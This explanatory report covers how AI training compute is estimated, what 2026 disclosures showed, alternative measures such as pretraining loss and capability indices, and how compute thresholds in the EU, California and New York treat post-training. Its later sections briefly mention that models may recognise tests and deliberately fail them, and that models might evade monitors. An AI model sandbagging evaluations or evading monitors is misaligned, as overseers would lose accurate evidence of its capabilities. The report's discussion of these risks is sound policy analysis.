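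Epoch AI calculated the Phi-4-reasoning figure from the number and length of the rollouts. Microsoft reported 90 training steps with 64 problems each and 8 rollouts per problem, which makes 46,080 rollouts. Epoch AI read an average length of roughly 10,000 tokens off a chart, giving a total of about 460 million tokens. It multiplied this by the model's 14 billion parameters and by 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Using 8 FLOP instead, to include the compute for generating the rollouts, would still give a total under 10^20 FLOP.

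Nvidia disclosed that reinforcement learning (RL) for Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 H100 hours. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, as in pretraining, and estimated 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but noted that utilisation might differ in RL. At 1 to 10% utilisation, the total would be 0.5 to 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Nvidia built the model from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, so RL added well under 1% to that on any of these assumptions.

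These two models also benefited from compute that isn't in their totals. Before RL, Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on examples from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia used examples from DeepSeek-R1. Both models score well for so little RL partly because another developer had already used compute to discover the reasoning in those examples. They are a poor guide to how much RL a frontier model needs.

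The tenfold rise in compute from o1 to o3 comes from the chart OpenAI showed at o3's launch, which Ord also used. OpenAI didn't say whether the chart's compute axis showed RL compute or all training compute. Epoch AI is almost certain that it showed RL compute, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored around 25% on the AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model trained with so little compute in total could hardly have solved any of the problems.

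That gives a ratio but no absolute size. In 2025 Epoch AI inferred that o1 and o3 were probably not many orders of magnitude behind the largest training runs, because DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-Nemotron Ultra had each used more than 10^23 FLOP for RL. Both figures now look too high, R1's by a factor of about 40 to 100, so o1 may have used much less RL than people assumed. That would fit a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which said that every company's spending on RL was still small and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was "enough to get huge gains". He added that companies were working to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars.

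At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI said it had used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. It gave no figure in FLOP, and the meaning of the claim depends on whether xAI compared chip time or FLOP. If it compared chip time, and its RL was as slow as R1-Zero's, RL took only 5 to 12% as many FLOP as pretraining. If it compared FLOP, RL took far more chip time than pretraining.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said in early 2026 that post-training its Composer 1.5 model had taken more compute than pretraining the base model. This is the clearest public case where counting only pretraining would miss more than half of a model's training compute. However, the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute depends on the base model as well as on the RL. A company that starts from a modest base model can pass 100% with a small fraction of the compute that OpenAI or Google uses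 for pretraining.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each major GPT model took far more training compute than the one before. In September 2025, Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had broken this pattern and had probably taken less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Epoch AI argues that reasoning training improved models much more per unit of compute than the pretraining GPT-4.5 had mainly relied on, so OpenAI could get a better model by putting more post-training into a smaller base. In principle, OpenAI could have kept adding RL until GPT-5's total compute passed GPT-4.5's. But RL had started from a very low level, and scaling it well required more training tasks and many experiments, for which OpenAI had little time because its competitors were close behind. Prices also suggest that GPT-5 is the smaller model. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5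 and $10 for GPT-5, and although prices reflect more than size, a fifteenfold difference is hard to explain if the models are the same size.

OpenAI's published losses support this account. They hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5's, so GPT-5 and its first successors evidently had weaker base models than GPT-4.5. The losses can't confirm the comparison of total compute, because they don't reflect RL compute.

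Epoch AI also expected the dip to be temporary, since OpenAI was about to get much more hardware. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, but without compute figures, outsiders can't tell whether that came mostly from larger runs, as Epoch AI expected, or from better methods.

### Anthropic's runs were smaller than outsiders thought

In December 2026 Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates. In the article that published Anthropic's loss curve, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute Claude models take, and that many used far less than 10^26 FLOP. He also clarified that the figure includes post-training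 and RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post.

Public estimates had been higher. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, estimated that leading frontier models used roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, most new Claude models turned out to have used no more than a tenth of that compute.

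One outside estimator explained where he might have gone wrong. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Claude Opus 4 models. He had worked backwards from what Anthropic charges. A price and a plausible profit margin imply a cost per token, and the cost per token implies a model size, if one also assumes how efficiently the chips run when serving customers. This gave him 650 billion active parameters. He then assumed 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens, and the rule of thumb did the rest:

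6 × (650 × 10^9) × (78 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26

After the disclosure he lowered the assumed efficiency, which reduced the model to about 450 billion active parameters, and halved the ratio to 60 tokens per parameter:

6 × (450 × 10^9) × (27 × 10^12) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25

Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, but they give estimates that differ fourfold. The number of tokens is assumed to grow in proportion to the parameter count, so estimated compute scales with the square of the parameter count, and underestimating that count by 30% roughly halves the estimate. Nesov also now suspects that Anthropic used 16-bit arithmetic where he had assumed 8-bit.

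The disclosure covers "most" of the year's Claude models, which leaves room for large exceptions. Nesov thinks that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. Anthropic releases several sizes of model, so the small ones alone could make up much of a majority. It's also unclear whether the total for a small model includes any of the compute that went into a larger model whose outputs it learned from. Anthropic also has an interest in reporting low figures. 机器之心 notes that since June the company has asked lawmakers to lower the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25, and low figures help make that case. Still, the figures are consistent with what Anthropic said about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, before it took that position.

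### What this does to compute datasets

Databases of training compute remain reliable for models whose developers publish parameter and token counts, but these are now mostly open models. Entries for the leading closed models rest on chains of assumptions like Nesov's. Estimators tend to share those assumptions, so their errors won't cancel out when averaged over many models. If the usual guess for a company's ratio of tokens to parameters is double the true value, that error affects the estimates for all of its models.

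Estimates of the compute used in a single run can differ just as much. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that some people put xAI's largest run at 10^27 FLOP, a figure it describes as dubious, while others put it closer to 10^26.

The trend in the largest runs may well hold after the correction, because it depends on the few biggest models and not on typical ones. But it is no longer safe to assume that the biggest runs produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large Scale AI Models* calculated that with fourfold annual growth, the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and exceed 10^27 by 2026. Anyone using that projection to identify frontier models in 2026 would have missed most of the Claude models released that year, including some that led the field.

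Errors in compute estimates also distort estimates of algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a model needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. Researchers usually infer efficiency from the improvement that compute doesn't explain. If Nesov's original figure for Opus was four times too high, a calculation that used it would attribute to extra compute some progress that came from better methods, and would understate the model's efficiency by a factor of four.

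According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks algorithmic progress has been so fast that total training compute now reflects capability much less well than pretraining loss does. He thinks a developer could possibly stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, and with no limit on its pace of research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

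### Most research compute never reaches a released model

The compute in a final training run, including its RL, is a small part of what a developer uses to create a model. Before that run, researchers test ideas at various scales, generate training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with all spending on research and development (R&D) compute at three companies:

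| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Because both also publish most of their models, Denain and Wu could estimate the FLOP of each final training run and convert it into dollars, using ranges for utilisation and the price of a chip hour. They matched each company's spending to models released about three months later.

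The shares for individual companies are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, but this is a lower bound because Denain and Wu could not remove Hailuo's experiments from the R&D total. Z.ai's filing counts only fees to outside compute providers, so the company's true R&D total is probably larger and its share smaller. All three shares are measured in dollars, and final runs probably take a larger share of the FLOP because experiments leave chips idle more often.

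Even so, final runs would have to cost several times more than estimated to become the main use of R&D compute at OpenAI or Z.ai. A competitor that learns which ideas worked could skip many failed experiments and copy a model for much less than it cost to develop. Companies behind the frontier might therefore put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

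AI companies must divide their compute between R&D and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI gave R&D the larger share in 2024 but split its compute roughly evenly in 2025. Its total capacity grew about 17-fold over those two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips. Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D. Its IPO filing shows $8.9 billion in compute costs for the first half of 2026, most of it for R&D and less than a third for serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026).

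With Denain and Wu's ranges for pretraining utilisation and chip prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $120 million to $560 million, or only 1 to 6% of that half-year bill. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 15 to 35% utilisation, these could together finish such a run in three to seven days. But a developer can't put all its chips on one run, since they are spread over many sites and busy with other work. A run with a lot of RL would also take longer and cost more.

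Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives some figures on how the company divides its R&D compute. From 13 to 20 July, about 12% went to AI-driven R&D and about 6% to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These are the company's own estimates for a single week, and neither separates pretraining from RL. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such measures, which could eventually provide the breakdown that outsiders can't estimate themselves.

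Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Most of its new models were still trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so much of the added spending must have gone to experiments, data and answering customers' questions, which a count of each model's training FLOP would leave out.

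## What could be counted instead of pretraining FLOP?

Some proposals count more of the compute that goes into a model. Others measure what the model can do instead. A developer knows a model's compute early, often before training starts. Capability results come later, but they are closer to what forecasters and regulators want to know.

### Adding up more of the training

The smallest change is to add post-training to the count. Epoch AI's estimates are already an unweighted sum of pretraining and post-training compute, and leave out everything else. In 2025 some of its staff joined writers from AI Policy Perspectives, a Google DeepMind newsletter, to explain why even this sum is misleading.

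Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and uses 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning (RL). Other models write some of its training data, which takes another 0.5 × 10^25. The model also learns from a teacher, a stronger model whose own training took 5 × 10^25. The total depends on what one includes:

| Count | Total |
|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 2 × 10^25 |
| Pretraining and RL (the plain sum) | 3 × 10^25 |
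| The plain sum and synthetic data | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| All of these and the teacher | 8.5 × 10^25 |

If a rule applied above 5 × 10^25 FLOP, this model would fall under it only with the widest count.

The plain sum of pretraining and RL compute would include most of the compute used to train a model like Cursor's Composer 1.5, which took more compute after pretraining than during it. But to calculate it, outsiders need to know how many tokens the model generated during RL, which few developers disclose. The sum also treats every FLOP as equally useful. The joint analysis argues that if OpenAI had used o1's reasoning compute to pretrain GPT-4o for longer, the scores would barely have changed. It also estimates that RL compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four to five times a year. Growth that fast can't last once RL takes up much of the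 training budget. Until then, two models with the same total can differ greatly in ability.

A developer can also lower the plain sum by moving work outside it, for example through distillation. A small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities give the student more information than the correct token alone would. DistilBERT, an early example that the joint analysis cites, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth. The plain sum includes the compute used to train the student, but not the compute used to train the teacher or run it over the data.

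Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about 25% as much as pretraining, the same proportion as in the invented model, though phi-4 is known for using an unusually large amount of synthetic data. Other work is harder to categorize. Kimi K2's developers used other models to generate whole practice environments for the Chinese open model, with tools, tasks and grading rules. Developers also train reward models, which grade attempts during RL, and may generate millions of responses for that training. OpenAI's researchers partly credited a general-purpose grader for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

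A wider sum would include all this, but it raises an accounting problem. If the invented model's teacher has taught ten students, counting its training in full for each one attributes 50 × 10^25 FLOP to a run that took 5 × 10^25. A tiny model for phones could then exceed a threshold meant for frontier models because its teacher was large. Splitting the teacher's training equally gives each student 0.5 × 10^25 and lowers the invented model's total from 8.5 to 4 × 10^25, but a developer could then lower every student's total by training more students.

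Sometimes even the developer doesn't know the teacher's compute. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning on examples from OpenAI's o3-mini, and OpenAI has not published o3-mini's training compute. The teacher may itself have been trained on another model's outputs. The more sources of compute a total includes, the more it depends on undisclosed figures, so a broad total may be less accurate than a narrow one for comparing companies.

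### Weighting the FLOP

A weighted sum would count each FLOP in proportion to the capability it adds. Epoch AI guesses that o1's reasoning training took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute and, on the tasks it targeted, helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. If it took exactly a tenth, and GPT-4o's pretraining is 1 unit, then 0.1 units of RL added as much capability as 9 more units of pretraining. Each RL FLOP should therefore count roughly 90 times as much as a pretraining FLOP. The invented model's weighted total would be (2 + 90 × 1) × 10^25, or 9.2 × 10^26.

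That total is probably much too high, because the returns to RL shrink as developers use more of it. The invented model uses half as much compute for RL as for pretraining, five times o1's assumed share. By Ord's estimate, which is itself shaky, a millionfold increase in RL is worth a hundredfold increase in pretraining. Five times more RL is worth only 5^(1/3), or about 1.7, times more pretraining. RL would therefore be worth 17 times the pretraining, not 46 times, and the total would be 3.4 × 10^26.

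A regulator could let the weight fall as RL grows, but the right weight would still vary between models. The joint analysis points out that the value of reasoning training may depend on how strong the pretrained model and the reward model are, and that researchers understand these interactions poorly. Regulators would also have to set the weights using data from past models, but developers keep changing their methods. If a rule fixed the weights, developers could shift compute to whichever stage the rule undervalued most. Developers would also have to disclose how they divide compute between stages, which most keep secret.

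Effective compute instead adjusts for better methods, by multiplying physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If the hypothetical model's developer can now get the same results with a fifth of the compute it would have needed at that date, the plain sum of 3 × 10^25 FLOP becomes 1.5 × 10^26. This measure would rise when a developer improves its models without using more compute, as Anthropic apparently did in 2026.

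A developer can find the multiplier by training small models with its old and new methods and comparing how much compute each method needs to reach the same loss. The multiplier can change with model size, and it misses improvements in RL, which don't show up in pretraining loss. Comparing benchmark scores instead would include RL, but then effective compute is mostly a capability score converted into FLOP, and the conversion adds uncertainty. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the developer's methods. A developer that wanted a low figure could choose a reference or a test on which its new methods look unimpressive.

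### Counting the whole company's compute

Another option is to count a developer's total research and development (R&D) compute instead of dividing it between models. The joint analysis suggests regulating organisations as one way around the disputes over what counts as training. The total includes compute for experiments, teacher models, synthetic data and reward models, whichever model they were for. Final training runs seem to take only a minority of R&D compute, so this measure covers most of what a count for each model leaves out.

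Counting the compute used for research requires the developer to report its chip hours, or at least its spending, and to separate research from serving customers. Outsiders can estimate the stock of chips from sales and shipments, with less help from developers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

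Measuring the stock of chips in FLOP per second may still understate how fast RL can grow. Bogaart and colleagues note that a new chip can improve inference much more than its raw speed suggests, which is why Epoch AI built a separate index of inference performance. RL runs spend most of their time generating rollouts, so a chip that generates tokens faster lets a developer do more RL even if its rated FLOP per second barely changes.

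The larger drawback is that total compute doesn't show what any particular model can do. A company can own many chips and use them badly, or mostly to answer customers' questions. It can also make its research look smaller by renting chips through a partner or by recording research as customer service. Research and customer service are getting harder to tell apart, because when a company's own AI agents do research, they use the same kind of inference as its customers. Still, total R&D compute is probably a better guide to how fast a company could improve its models than the FLOP of its last training run.

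### Reporting a score with its cost

Even a perfect count of training compute doesn't measure what happens when someone uses the model. The joint analysis gives the example of o3, which did much better with tools than without them, even though its training was the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, similarly makes a model more capable by giving it access to files and other programs.

Several evaluators report performance as a curve against cost, time or tokens. METR (2026) describes one version, in which a person's score and an agent's score both depend on how much each spends. To compare them, the evaluator converts both amounts of spending to one unit, such as dollars. On most tasks today, the agent's curve probably flattens sooner than the person's, so an agent that is ahead on a small budget can fall behind on a large one, which a score at a single budget would not show.

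ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI visual puzzles, publishes each model's cost per task alongside its score. When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, ARC Prize reported that it scored 75.7% on a limited budget and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. A reader who saw only the higher score would not know that o3 could get most of the way there with less than a hundredth of the compute.

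These charts usually have a logarithmic cost axis, so each equal step to the right multiplies the cost, and expensive progress can look steady. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* adds that sampling many answers from an ordinary model can also produce a nearly straight line over part of the range. A straight line for o1 was therefore weak evidence that it reasoned better than brute force, though Forethought's author guesses that it did. Adding a curve for repeated sampling from an older model would make the chart much more informative.

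The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that raising the total token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. On maths and academic questions, where one benchmark stopped at 5 million tokens, the improvement was about 22%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, performance was still improving at ten times the budget that public evaluations typically report.

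More tokens don't help on every task. The Decoder reports that every model AISI tested on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, levelled off within the standard budget. Extra compute helped most where an agent could check its own work, for instance by running code. AISI roughly estimates, according to The Decoder, that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. An evaluator that stops every attempt at 10 million tokens would therefore record failures on week-long tasks that the agent might have completed with more.

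These curves are expensive to measure. In AISI's tests of hacking ability, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so a few more points on a hard task can take as many tokens as all the earlier ones combined. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one agent leaderboard cost about $40,000 for 21,730 attempts, or less than $2 each. If every attempt used its full budget, raising the budgets tenfold would bring the total to about $400,000.

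Most of that cost comes from the test with the largest budget, however. Testing separately at 1, 10 and 100 million tokens uses up to 111 million tokens per task, 100 million of them in the last test. An evaluator could often skip the smaller tests by running the agent once at the largest budget and recording how many tokens it had used when it solved each task. This can slightly distort the curve if the agent knows its budget and plans accordingly.

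A developer could make its curve look better by charging less than its models cost to run, since evaluators usually see only the price. Counting tokens avoids this, but a token from a large model takes more compute than one from a small model. Developers can also report only the range in which their model does best. An outside evaluator that publishes prices, token counts and dates can prevent much of this.

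### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to share a measure of results that doesn't depend on benchmarks. He argues for pretraining loss, beginning with its link to compression. If a model assigns a token probability p, a program can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts text better also compresses it better. Pachocki believes most of AI's surprising new abilities come from progress on this task. A measure of it should therefore remain useful as AI systems take over more of the research, whichever methods they find.

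*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central paragraph, in which Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss on OpenAI's test text reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. At 0.69, the typical probability of the correct token is one half, and the text compresses to one bit per token, compared with 1.3 bits for GPT-4. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months, instead of about three years at the earlier rate.

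Pachocki also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and expects current ways of checking their alignment to become less effective. He therefore proposes common limits based on loss and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

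A developer can measure loss throughout pretraining and stop the run when it reaches the limit, but can test a finished assistant only after post-training. As Lorica points out, loss has also remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss reflects improvements in data and methods, which a FLOP count does not.

But nobody knows in advance what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI development quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Raschka stresses that loss measures prediction, not success at tasks, though he finds it striking how well the two correlate.

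*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower loss isn't always the more accurate one. For example, two models might answer questions with two options. One gives its preferred option a probability of 0.95 and is right 80% of the time, so its loss is −0.8 ln 0.95 − 0.2 ln 0.05, or about 0.64. The other gives its preferred option 0.75 and is right 75% of the time, for a loss of about 0.56. The second model is less accurate but has the lower loss because it isn't overconfident. Such differences in confidence matter most when two models perform similarly.

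*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, details Kaplan's three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not account for RL, so a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. A low loss could still justify caution, but a high loss would not show that a model is safe.

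His second objection is that a developer could change how it trains a model to make the loss look worse, at almost no cost and without weakening the model. As a crude example, the developer could flatten the model's predictions so that the probability it gives the right token falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The loss on that token would rise from 0.22 to 0.51, but the model would still rank the same token first, and the developer could undo the change later. An auditor could catch this by readjusting the probabilities before scoring them. It would be harder to catch a developer that left material similar to the test text out of pretraining and added it in a later stage.

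Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, also thinks it would be easy to raise loss while barely harming the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a developer deliberately sabotages its score on a known dataset. That exception matters because a developer near a limit would have a strong reason to sabotage its score. Doing so would be harder if an outside auditor kept the test set secret and changed it from time to time.

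Davidmanheim's own concern was the tokenizer. He writes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token and would make them look closer to any common limit. The auditor can correct for this fairly simply by adding up the loss over a whole text and dividing by the text's length in characters or bytes, which is the same for every model. OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments were not hard and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal.

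Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would lead developers to put more effort into RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments, and it says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Capping pretraining could therefore make models less safe at a given level of ability. This objection seems stronger than the one about gaming, because auditors can improve a test, but no version of pretraining loss can discourage developers from using more RL.

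According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns that developers could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Stein-Perlman makes a similar criticism of any limit on model capabilities. Developers would keep accumulating better methods, and when the pause ended, perhaps because another country had stolen those methods, progress could jump. He prefers caps on compute.

METR's staff were more favourable. Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, called loss "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes, and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. Tenobrus, again speaking personally, was unsure that loss was exactly the right measure for pacing but preferred it to compute alone. Neither view conflicts with Kaplan's first objection, since Pachocki also wants limits based on "other measurements", though which ones is still unsettled.

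### Capability indices

Don't Worry About the Vase complained on 30 November that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete alternative to loss. Four days later Kaplan proposed tracking three other measures alongside loss: a finished model's overall capability (on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI), its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies, where they could test models that the public can't use.

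The ECI covers much of what the other measures miss, because RL, better data, teacher models and longer reasoning can all raise a model's score. Epoch AI can calculate the score without knowing how a developer divided its compute and, for public models, without the developer's cooperation. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174, which was 5 points above GPT-6 Astra's.

Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method so that it can state how certain a ranking is. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% chance that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% chance that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The new method changed scores by only about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. If developers adopted a limit based on the index, they could state it as a probability, such as no more than a 5% chance that a new model is more capable than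 a named older one.

The index still depends on which benchmarks go into it. A different choice can make an acceleration disappear, as it did in the index that Epoch AI built from WeirdML V2. The spacing of the scores comes from a statistical model, so 5 points may not mean as much at 170 as they did at 130. The ECI and METR's time horizon also test similar kinds of work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

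Good tests are also running out. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A single score also leaves out the inference budget, so the ECI would be more informative if it reported the budget used to achieve each score.

Developers now have an incentive to cheat by inflating their scores on an index, but using the index as a limit would give them an incentive to lower their scores, which is easier. They could test a model with poor instructions, too few tokens or no tools, then release it with good instructions, more tokens and tools. Outside evaluators could counter this by working to get the best performance from each model, which requires the large budgets that AISI describes.

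If models increasingly recognise tests, as Pachocki expects, a capable model could also deliberately fail some of them, and its score would be too low even if the developer was honest. Pretraining loss is probably less vulnerable to this, because the evaluator calculates it directly from the probabilities that a base model gives to ordinary text. Measuring both pretraining loss and test scores would give the best evidence. If a finished model scored much lower than others with the same loss and similar RL, it would be worth investigating, and evaluators could start with Kaplan's proposed tests of whether it can evade monitors.

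## How do laws that use compute thresholds handle post-training and inference?

The main laws on advanced AI still use training compute to decide which models they cover. They generally count post-training along with pretraining, but none counts the compute a finished model uses to answer users. A developer can therefore push a model over a threshold with enough reinforcement learning (RL), but not by letting it think for longer when it answers.

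| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Post-training | Private synthetic data | Inference in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | counts | counts | doesn't count |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | counts | not mentioned | doesn't count |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 10^26, plus a minimum cost | not spelled out | not mentioned | doesn't count |
| US executive order of 2023, now revoked | 10^26 | counted | not counted | didn't count |

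### The EU's cumulative count

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. *Article 51* presumes that a model has systemic risk if "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

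The Act's preamble explains that the total includes compute used to improve a model "prior to deployment", such as for pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, in particular any that contributes directly to updating its parameters. This covers RL, which updates parameters, although the guidelines don't name it. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

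The Commission is less explicit about whether rollouts count. It counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data that the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Rollouts are also text that a model generates privately for training, so the same reasoning should apply to them, even to groups of rollouts that teach the model nothing because every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed.

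Developers can leave evaluations, failed experiments, publicly accessible synthetic data, and the training of teacher models and reward models out of the EU count. For the invented model in the previous section, the count would be 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which excludes the 5 × 10^25 used to train its teacher. A developer could train a huge teacher, release only small students and stay below the threshold. The law might still cover the teacher, because the Commission treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product.

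The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pretraining run, and it treats any later development by the same company as part of the same model. The company has to track its compute throughout, so another round of RL a year after release would add to the total. Compute used to answer users' questions wouldn't count, because it doesn't train the model. But if the developer later trained on those answers, the rule on private synthetic data could arguably bring the compute used to generate them into the total.

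### The American rules

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order referred only to the computing power used to train a model, but according to Epoch AI, the count included both pretraining and post-training but excluded synthetic data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

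California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept the 10^26 threshold but is more explicit about which compute counts toward it. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer. A company that trains a model above the threshold, called a "frontier model", must publish a report on the model when releasing it. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks.

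New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold and a minimum compute cost of $100 million. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, which addressed a gap in the EU's count. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that bring it much closer to California's law.

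### A model that crosses the line through RL

Suppose a company pretrains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 3 × 10^24 for RL. Pretraining alone leaves the model 20% below the EU's line, and RL takes it 10% above:

8 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^24 = 1.1 × 10^25

This model would have been below the law's threshold if only pretraining counted, as Heim and Koessler advise. Leaving out rollouts would not change the result, because generating them takes about 2 of every 8 FLOP in RL and the total without them would still be 1.025 × 10^25 FLOP.

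The company should estimate its total compute before pretraining starts. If its plans already include the RL, it has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates that the company believes are accurate to within 30%, so an honest advance estimate of 9 × 10^24 would have been acceptable. The company would then have had to notify the Commission once it saw that the total would be higher.

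The outcome can change if a different company does the RL. The Commission generally treats a company that modifies someone else's model as responsible for the result only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here the share is 3/8, or 37.5%, so the second company would be responsible. It would also have to count the compute used to train the weights it started from, which brings its model's total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

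With 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of RL, the combined total would still exceed 10^25, but the modification would be only 31% of the original compute. The second company would normally have no duties as the model's provider, and the first company's own model would remain at 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so neither would have to notify anyone. The 37.5% figure is also open to dispute, because for models below the systemic-risk line the guidelines define training compute more narrowly, as compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. If generating rollouts does not count, the share drops to 28%.

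If the second company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the limit becomes a third of a fixed number, which is 10^23 FLOP for a base model below the systemic-risk line. The second company would then become responsible after using about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, one-eightieth of the limit that would apply if the first company had published its figure.

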